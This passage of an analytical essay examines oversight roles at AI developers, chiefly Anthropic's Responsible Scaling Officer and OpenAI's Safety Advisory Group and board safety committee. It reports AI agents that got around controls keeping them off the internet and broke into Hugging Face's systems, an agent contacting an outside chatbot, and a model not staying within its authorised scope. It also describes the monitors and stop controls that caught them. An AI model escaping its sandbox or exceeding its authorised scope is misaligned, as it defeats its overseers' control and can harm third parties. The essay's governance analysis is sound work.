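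- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
- overseeing how the company implements the policy, including whether it allocates enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports that someone may have broken the policy
- making judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies

The duty to approve decisions gives the RSO the most leverage, because it is a co-signature. Only "relevant" decisions need his approval, and the policy doesn't define the word. But he also interprets the policy, so he can presumably decide what is relevant, which is an unusual advantage. If a plant's safety engineer had the same power, a manager who relabeled a restart as a "maintenance test" would have to persuade the engineer to accept the label.

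The drawback is that one person proposes the rules, interprets them, approves decisions under them and handles complaints that someone broke them. A bank would normally split this work between compliance and internal audit. Anthropic partly compensates by commissioning an outside review about once a year. The reviewers check whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

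### How a Risk Report gets approved

The RSO's best-defined power concerns Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it believes the benefits justify the danger. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. Misalignment means goals or behaviour that conflict with what the developers intended. Whoever approves such a report must judge whether the evidence supports its claims.

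Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft a report. They ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence, and usually consult trusted outsiders as well. The draft and the feedback then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the RSO, who decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans to develop or deploy models. After approving the report, they must promptly send it, with their decisions and the internal feedback, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees own no shares in Anthropic and can elect members of its board.

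Sending the feedback along with the report is a good rule. Suppose an engineer writes that the company's monitoring would miss a model that sabotaged code slowly over several weeks. Her criticism reaches the directors without her going around her boss, which Rodney Rocha was unwilling to do at NASA. But the directors receive it only after the two executives have approved the report, and nobody has to answer it or pause the plan in the meantime.

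Anthropic can also deploy a new model without waiting for a Risk Report. If it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed before, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy sets out no approval procedure for these analyses. If it uses a significantly riskier model only internally, the analysis is due within 30 days of determining that the model is that risky, so staff could have been using it for weeks by then. The RSO's leverage over a particular release therefore comes mainly from his general duty to approve relevant decisions.

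### When the board and the trust must approve

In one situation, both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the chief executive and the RSO giving their consent. Suppose Anthropic concludes that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, but that a rival's model already offers much the same help. Anthropic calls this kind of argument marginal risk analysis, and the extra approval is required if it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The report must then also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

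The extra approval makes sense here, because almost any release can look harmless next to what the rest of the industry is doing. But it also gives the two executives a reason to avoid that comparison, since they can approve the report alone if they describe the risk as low in itself. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether a comparison with rivals played a "major role", and the RSO is responsible for interpreting the policy.

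The LTBT gained further powers in April 2026, with version 3.2 of the RSP. It can now require an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, Anthropic needs its approval to select external reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. The trustees therefore no longer depend entirely on what the executives choose to tell them. However, a future version could remove these powers over the trustees' objections. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the RSP and the board approves them, while the trust only has to be consulted.

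### The role against the five features

Version 3.4 has no rule on who appoints the RSO, who can dismiss him, or how long he serves. The table compares the rest of the policy with the five features that can give an oversight function leverage.

| Feature | What version 3.4 provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removal protection | Nothing | Who may remove the RSO, on what grounds and with what notice |
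| Reporting line | The RSO and chief executive send approved Risk Reports to the board and the LTBT | Whom the RSO answers to, and whether he ever meets the directors without the chief executive |
| Resources | The RSO oversees whether the company allocates enough resources to the policy | His own budget, staff and pay |
| Decision rights | He approves Risk Reports with the chief executive, and approves relevant development and deployment decisions | What happens if the two disagree |
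| Escalation rights | The board receives updates on reports of noncompliance | Whether the RSO can take his own objection to the board or the trust |

The lack of a rule on disagreement is probably the most serious gap. Both men must apparently approve a Risk Report, so either can hold it up by refusing. But the duty to inform the board and the trust begins only after approval. If the RSO refused to sign, the directors might not hear about it, and no published rule would stop the chief executive from seeking a replacement who would sign.

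Anthropic may have unpublished rules on some of these points, for example in its board's resolutions. But outsiders cannot rely on them, and a future RSO may discover that a supposed rule was only a custom. Anthropic could fix the worst problem by adding one sentence requiring that any refusal by the RSO go to the board and the trust within a few days, and that the plan stay on hold until they answer.

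### A founder as the checker

Both known holders of the post have been co-founders. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took over from Sam McCandlish in October 2024. He apparently still held it in April 2026, when *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, listed the chief science officer alongside the chief executive, the board and the LTBT as a "veto point" on big advances in capability. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a successor since.

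As a founder, Kaplan has much of the leverage that the policy leaves out. He is probably already in the meetings where plans take shape, so he doesn't need a formal right to attend them. He understands the research well enough to notice a weak argument, whereas NASA's safety officials often had to rely on the shuttle programme's own analysis. He would also be hard to dismiss quietly, since a founder's departure over a safety dispute would be international news. But these advantages belong to Kaplan personally, and an RSO hired from outside would have the same six duties without his standing.

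Kaplan's financial stake gives him a reason not to delay a model. Each of the seven co-founders, including Kaplan, owns shares worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If a delay cut the share price by 5%, he would lose at least $1 billion on paper. As chief science officer, he also has a professional interest in the success of the research whose risks he assesses.

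The earlier inequality needs another term to capture this. A founder who would keep his shares after leaving has less to fear from dismissal than most officers, but he loses money if his objection succeeds. Let C be what a successful objection would cost him. He then objects if

q(B − C) > dL

With the earlier values of 20 for B, 10 for L and 0.1 for d, he needs at least a 5% chance of success to object if C is zero, and 20% if C is 15. If C is larger than B, he never objects, and removal protection doesn't help because it doesn't affect C.

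C is hard to estimate. Somebody with $20 billion may barely notice losing $1 billion, and may care far more about avoiding a disaster he has warned about for years. But the chief executive is in the same position, with a similar stake, many of the same colleagues and the same briefing. As in the two-signatory example, this similarity reduces what the second signature adds. An RSO with no shares and a different professional background would probably catch more of the errors that Amodei misses, if he listened to her.

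### Reports that someone has broken the policy

Anthropic employees who suspect a breach of the RSP can report it anonymously or under their own names. According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, these reports went to the RSO under the policy Anthropic published in December 2025. That policy covered only breaches of the RSP. It seemed to be open to research partners and evaluation organisations as well as staff.

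The RSO is a sensible default for a complaint that a team skipped a test, but a bad one for a complaint that he approved a misleading Risk Report. He approves every Risk Report, so many of the most serious complaints would be partly about him.

In March 2026 Anthropic posted an updated policy that it had released internally the month before. Anthropic says the update expands the reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. Version 3.4 of the RSP requires such a policy to give staff a choice of recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to him. If a report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. The RSP's changelog records no change to this clause since February, so it was probably already in place when Anthropic posted the policy in March.

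The company must promptly investigate each report, document what it finds, and correct any breach. It must also protect whoever made the report from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, which makes it harder for an executive to hide a complaint from the board by dismissing it. If a report is confirmed and involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly, and it may also tell the public.

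These rules are better than those most of the oversight officers in earlier sections had, but they don't require a report about Amodei, the chief executive, to go to a director. An employee could choose between the RSO, who makes the key decisions jointly with Amodei, and an executive who probably answers to him. Even for reports about the RSO, the policy doesn't require the director to be independent of management, and Amodei sits on the board. Requiring reports about either man to go to an independent director would solve both problems.

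Anthropic has published some of its failures to comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter deadline had led to rushed work. The explanation is plausible, and disclosing a delay of only three days suggests that the company was not trying to hide its mistakes. Still, a company that writes its own rules can respond to a breach by relaxing the rule instead of improving its compliance.

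### The end of the commitment to pause

Until February 2026, the RSO could appeal to a much firmer rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't.

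Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. As in Bouvard and Lee's model of competing financial firms, this is a better reason to impose the same rules on everyone than to accept dropping them. Anthropic seems to agree, since it calls for outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all leading developers.

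The policy still contains some conditional commitments. If Anthropic develops a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does. Since version 3.1, the policy has also explicitly allowed the company to pause in any other circumstances.

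Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He also gives the company credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule. He now regards the RSP as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

The change probably reduced the RSO's leverage. Under the old policy, he could say that the safeguards were not ready and that he had no choice under the rule, much as a bank's risk manager can when a limit breach goes to the board automatically. Now he has to argue that a particular model's risks outweigh its benefits, and Amodei can disagree without breaking any rule. But a strict rule that the company was going to abandon as soon as it became expensive would not have given him much leverage either.

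Under the new policy, a model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the overall pace of AI progress, compared with both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI. Anthropic rewrote this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July version makes clear that a constant pace of progress doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic says the threshold had proved difficult to define. But the chief executive and the RSO propose such changes, and their own decisions get more scrutiny once a model crosses the threshold.

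Anthropic told investors in an amended share registration filing that it might soon reach the threshold, and that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration straight away, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. By 10 November 2026 the wording had apparently become "has met", but the source for this, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), is an AI-written Swedish summary of other organisations' reports and needs some caution. If it is right, the two rewrites at least did not prevent Anthropic from declaring the threshold crossed just before selling shares to the public.

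On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is good evidence that the company will sometimes accept a delay without its old commitment, but not that the RSO has leverage. Amodei may have wanted the pause all along, and nobody outside the company knows whether Kaplan pressed for it, agreed to it or opposed it.

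### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic has increasingly invited outsiders to check its risk assessments. The RSP requires an external review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the risk. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT can each decide that the public version leaves out that much, so the executives cannot avoid a review by insisting that the cuts are minor. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on companies like it for their income.

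However, the review can come too late to affect the decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. By then the two executives may have approved the report and released the model. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the LTBT consider the report, and says it may require this.

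METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already done reviews of this kind. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of the February 2026 Risk Report, draws on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In October METR questioned the methods in a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low, according to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. METR is evidently willing to criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public, but this was an easy case for the company because the criticism did not imply that Anthropic should stop anything.

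On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and that METR can publicly object to those without revealing the content. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

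Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Reuters reports that experts doubt the evaluators' independence because Anthropic chose them. The LTBT's power to approve reviewers helps with formal reviews of Risk Reports, but the RSP doesn't require Anthropic to keep anyone permanently on site.

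The team is also small, with six evaluators for a company of about 5,300 employees. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell's company sells security services and has some interest in larger audits, but his point is reasonable. The evaluators will have to choose what to examine, and they may miss a serious problem in something they had no time to read.

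Outside review partly makes up for what the RSO lacks. METR's staff own no Anthropic shares and do not depend on Amodei for promotion, so they can say plainly what an employee might soften. An RSO with doubts about a model could also cite their findings instead of relying on his own opinion, which would raise q, his chance of success. And the executives may fix a problem early to avoid a critical public report, much as the head of a federal agency may act to avoid a seven-day letter.

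But METR has no power to delay a model. If its evaluators concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was inadequate, the company could still release the model and answer the criticism later. Somebody inside the company has to be willing to refuse a release, and the evaluators don't make the RSO any harder to replace. The evaluators would help most if they sent their findings to the board and the trust before each major release, and if the directors knew whether the RSO agreed with those findings.

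### How secure the trust is

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and is now worth more than $1 trillion. The LTBT can appoint four of its seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three seats, according to NPR. An RSO who lost an argument with the chief executive could therefore hope for support from a board whose majority is chosen by trustees who own no shares. Few of the chief risk officers and auditors in earlier sections had a board appointed this way.

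However, the founders can abolish the trust if all seven agree and a majority of the voting shareholders supports them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the October registration filing, Mowshowitz concludes that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to take control only once enough founders have left.

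Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if the trustees wanted to hold back a model for a couple of months of extra tests, the founders and employees could together neutralise the trustees' control. Employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, so many would have a financial reason to oppose a delay. But they might also be among the people most worried about the model, and public investors may dislike a company that abolishes its own safeguards during a safety dispute.

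All seven founders must agree to dissolve the trust, so Kaplan, as a founder, has a veto that is not among the RSO's duties. If he refused to approve a model and the trustees supported him, the other founders could not dissolve the trust without his consent. An RSO who was not a founder would not have this veto.

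## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and board safety committee

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, makes release decisions himself or names someone to make them, whereas Anthropic's chief executive shares them with an oversight officer. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company, advises Altman. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), made up of directors, can overrule him and halt a release, but there is no public record of it doing either.

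Most of the rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a voluntary policy on risks of "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). No new version seems to have appeared by the start of December, so the 2025 text is still the best guide to how the company decides.

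### From test results to a release

The framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI must have safeguards during development too.

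Suppose OpenAI has built a model that might help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, which would meet the High threshold. Staff run automated tests and send the SAG the results in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial.

If the model has crossed the threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the harm could happen, such as a user tricking the model into dropping its refusals. It also covers how well each safeguard works, how much risk remains, and any notable gaps in the evidence. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose an alternative, such as releasing the model only to vetted laboratories.

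The SAG's recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or his delegate. He decides whether to release the model, and he may accept a risk that the SAG considers too high. The SSC has "visibility into processes" and can review his decision, and the board can reverse it. But the framework doesn't require him to tell the SSC that he has rejected the SAG's advice, or to wait for the SSC's view before releasing the model.

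OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones. It must rigorously confirm the release, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but unlike Anthropic's policy, the framework does not require the board to approve the change.

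### Advice that cannot hold anything up

The SAG has a weak right to recommend decisions. Under the framework, leadership can decide without the SAG's participation, and the SAG cannot "filibuster". It must also try to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

Without this rule, a busy committee could delay a harmless update for weeks by failing to meet. But OpenAI could instead prevent that with a deadline. For example, the decision could pass to the SSC if the SAG had not answered within ten days.

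The SAG has more influence over how OpenAI classifies a model. It approves the company's descriptions of each threat, decides whether the framework covers a model in unclear cases, and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it finds that a model has reached the High threshold without adequate safeguards, Altman can release the model only against a written finding that the release would break company policy. The SAG makes the first classification, whereas managers at the drug maker Wittman Pharma weakened the quality unit by classifying a defect as "minor" themselves. Leadership's right to make "all final decisions" may still let Altman overrule the SAG's classification.

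Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. An engineer who learned that Altman had rejected the advice could raise a concern under the company's complaints policy. That makes it harder to overrule the SAG quietly, and it may help the group more than its formal role does.

The SAG gained at least one clear decision right in 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises a document OpenAI published that November on managing risk from training to release. Under that document, any employee can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, and when people disagree, the SAG decides. The document is vaguer about decisions on the models themselves, which the SAG may review at each stage, from research to staff use to public release.

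### One-year terms and no budget

Leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. The framework has no rule on removing a member early, but leadership hardly needs one, because every member's term ends within a year. Altman could then replace a member who had opposed a release and cite the "fresh and timely perspectives" that the framework asks for.

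New members have some value, since the Navy's submarine safety staff grew complacent after years without an accident. A non-renewable three-year term would protect members better and still bring in new people. The chair needs this protection most, because she makes any final decision for the group.

In an emergency, OpenAI can ask the SAG to handle a report urgently, and the chair should coordinate with leadership on an immediate response. This speeds up the advice but does not let the chair stop anything on her own.

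The 2025 revision changed the tests and reports much more than it changed who makes the decisions. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a dedicated Preparedness team already did the technical work and reported regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. When OpenAI announced that version, it also gave leadership the power to make decisions and the board the right to reverse them.

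The framework gives the SAG no budget of its own. Leadership is responsible for "resourcing the implementation", including any extra work on safeguards. Altman therefore controls the money even when the SAG wants an expensive study of a model he is keen to release.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

An earlier promise shows the danger of leaving a team's resources to leadership's discretion. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

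In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work, reported that the team had never come close to 20% and that leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures to confirm or refute this, but the account is consistent with what Leike wrote.

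The promise was also smaller than it sounded. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and so owed the team 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use each year after that, the team's share would fall from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth. A promise to a safety team at a fast-growing company needs to be a share of current resources, and somebody other than the chief executive should check whether the company keeps it.

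The superalignment team did research and had no power over releases, so its experience is only indirect evidence about the SAG. But the SAG depends on the same leadership for resources, and OpenAI has not even publicly promised it a specific amount.

OpenAI has since found a more reliable way to supply computing power for one safety measure. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's requirement for automated monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates its stronger models with tools, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A research team cannot do this work without also providing computing power for the monitoring, so the safety staff don't have to ask for chips each time. This arrangement lasts only as long as leadership keeps the requirement.

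### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Its first members included Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. In September 2024 OpenAI turned the SSC into an independent committee without him, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In an update on its voluntary safety commitments before the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the SSC could "delay a release until safety concerns are resolved".

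The committee's power became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the restructuring after OpenAI made commitments about safety and control.

As Delaware's attorney general described the commitments, the SSC remains a committee of the Foundation's board. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is acceptable under the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not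 shareholders' financial interests.

Few of the oversight bodies in earlier sections had this much formal power. The Preparedness Framework understates that power, since it gives the SSC only a right of review and leaves reversals to "the Board". The framework predates the restructuring, and OpenAI now has two boards, so it is unclear which one this refers to. The commitments to the attorneys general should take precedence in a dispute. Altman could change the framework fairly easily, but going back on a commitment to state officials would be much riskier.

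Releases don't require the SSC's approval, so it has to learn of a problem in time to use its veto. Its members are part-time directors who rely on the company's staff for test results, and the framework doesn't give the SAG a right to take a rejected recommendation to them. At the time of the restructuring, three of the four members also sat on the company's board, and Altman sat on both boards. OpenAI could fix much of this by requiring that any rejected SAG recommendation go to the SSC at once and that the release wait a few days for its answer.

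Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. The lack of any known veto could mean that the committee approves whatever Altman sends. It could also mean that he avoids proposing releases the committee would block, as the trader in Landier and colleagues' model proposes safer assets when she expects a rejection. OpenAI could help outsiders judge which explanation is right by publishing how many releases the committee reviewed each year and how many it delayed or changed, without naming the models.

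### Lawyers and the second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with new AI laws in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, including single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in losses. When it published the new framework, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the new framework refers readers to it for details of how the company makes release decisions.

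The legal department has more control over changes to OpenAI's newer framework than over changes to its Preparedness Framework. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. For the newer framework, the SAG is one of seven bodies and executives that may propose changes, while the legal department runs the process and determines which changes are necessary. Material changes go to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to get approval from either or to wait for their comments. OpenAI publishes material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them.

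The arrangement has some of the drawbacks of placing compliance under the general counsel. Lawyers who have to defend the company may prefer rules that commit it to as little as possible. For example, if the SAG wanted the framework to require a month of outside testing for every major model, the lawyers could reply that no law requires it and that a written promise would create a legal risk if the company broke it.

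But lawyers have a strong reason to make the company follow what it publishes. Under the newer framework, OpenAI releases a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable, and it documents why, drawing on the SAG's recommendations. An executive who ignored the SAG would have to explain why in a record that might later matter in court. The SAG's advice could carry more weight under a legal document than under a voluntary one, even though the group has less say over the text.

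### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI delayed its work several times in 2026. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, its AI agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI began to suspect that another model, Astra, had Critical cyber capabilities.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or delayed | Reason |
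|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Staff access to a model trained for long tasks | Failures that earlier tests had missed |
| After the July breach | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face breach |
| 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | It could not rule out that Astra was at Critical |
| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The breach and the concerns about Astra |
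| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent in training had contacted an outside chatbot |
| Reported 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first pause, and a Reuters report relaying the *Wall Street Journal* describes the last. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. The pauses did not stop the release of the first Astra model. OpenAI declared on 1 September that the model was at Critical and released it two days later with extra safeguards.

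The Preparedness Framework requires more than OpenAI's August slowdown, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described as a requirement of the framework. For a model at Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text sets out controls only for High, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical.

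On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating. The next day it paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Other training continued. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days later, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient under the framework.

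OpenAI can argue that the order to halt never applied, because it had specified the new controls by the time it confirmed the rating. To its credit, it also acted before it was sure. But it wrote the standard and judged its own compliance within a few weeks, while it was preparing to release the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, had criticized a similar looseness when the 2025 version came out. It argued that the framework was not much of a commitment, because it generally did not specify how sure the company had to be that the safeguards worked.

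### Who decided to pause

OpenAI's three posts on Astra from 7 August to 1 September attribute the decisions to "we" and mention neither the SAG nor the SSC. The SAG was probably involved in August, because its job is to judge whether a model may have reached Critical. It is not publicly known whether the SAG proposed the pauses or whether Altman resisted them. The record on GPT-6.1 Astra appears no clearer.

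Outside pressure can explain much of OpenAI's decision to stop the research runs that could reach the internet. By August its models had broken into another company's systems, and Axios noted that AI developers were facing more scrutiny after such incidents. Even an executive with no interest in his safety advisers would have wanted to avoid a second break-in, and stopping those runs was ordinary incident response.

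Some of the other pauses are better evidence of internal leverage. OpenAI withdrew staff access to the long-running model because of failures it found in its own limited use. In September the agent had only limited contact with the outside world, and the company's own monitors caught it, yet OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, which followed internal tests and delayed a product, is closest to the kind the SAG exists to influence. But Altman may have wanted to make all of these decisions anyway, in which case the SAG had no leverage over them, however good its advice was.

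The two explanations can work together, so the timing doesn't settle the matter. A safety researcher who asked for better isolation in June might have failed to get it, then found in August that everybody agreed with her. In the earlier inequality, the breach would have raised q, her chance of success, without giving her any new rights. That kind of leverage can fade as people forget the incident.

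The rules OpenAI introduced after the breach may last longer. If a monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This gives staff well below the chief executive a form of the right to stop work. Because staff are expected to pause when they are unsure, they do not have to prove the danger first, as NASA's engineers had to during Columbia's last flight.

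The September incident was an early test of these arrangements. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. If this alert fell under the 30-minute rule, the teams missed the deadline. They may have needed time to understand an unfamiliar problem or hesitated to interrupt an expensive run.

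OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If the control fails, the output of the most advanced research models also stops. That removes the technical reasons for delay, but someone still has to give the instruction and be confident that their manager won't hold it against them.

OpenAI said on 1 December that the autumn pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. It proposed common standards but did not say who would enforce them. If the pause hurt OpenAI's position as much as the company says, it was more than a public gesture. But that harm also gives leadership a reason to resist the next pause,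 when there may be no recent break-in to strengthen the SAG's argument.

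## Oversight roles at other AI developers, and what the law requires

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all promise to require a senior person's approval before publicly releasing a dangerous model. Their published frameworks differ in how clearly they identify that person and how close the person is to the people who build the model. New laws and codes in Europe and the United States call for developers to assign or describe such responsibilities, but leave much of the detail to them.

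*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers. The median score for risk governance was 20%, but a developer that copied the best existing commitment on each point would have scored 75%, a wider gap than for any other part of the frameworks. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic had a similar role. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. These scores measure what companies have published, which may be less than what they do, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta have all revised their frameworks since.

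### Google DeepMind's unnamed approver

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Staff test each new frontier model against the thresholds before its first release outside the company. If the model reaches one, they develop safeguards and assess the remaining risk. For the more serious thresholds, they also write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. The release can go ahead only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable.

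This is close to a co-signature, because the release cannot go ahead if the approver does nothing. Some internal uses need the same approval. For example, if a model has reached a threshold for AI research or misalignment, staff cannot use it to automate AI research until the governance function approves.

But Google DeepMind doesn't identify the governance function. It could be a committee of safety specialists or the executive who wants the release, and the two would provide very different checks. The framework's governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures", but doesn't specify a body, officer or deadline. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update that added this section, calls it "thin".

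Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. This forum may be the governance function in question, though Google does not connect the two. The AGI Futures Council includes members of Alphabet's board, but it only offers views and recommendations on long-term questions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* says that the Responsibility and Safety Council "evaluates" research and projects, but does not specify whether it can stop any of them. The company's chief operating officer co-chairs that council, which gives it access to top management but also means that an executive is checking work she helps to run.

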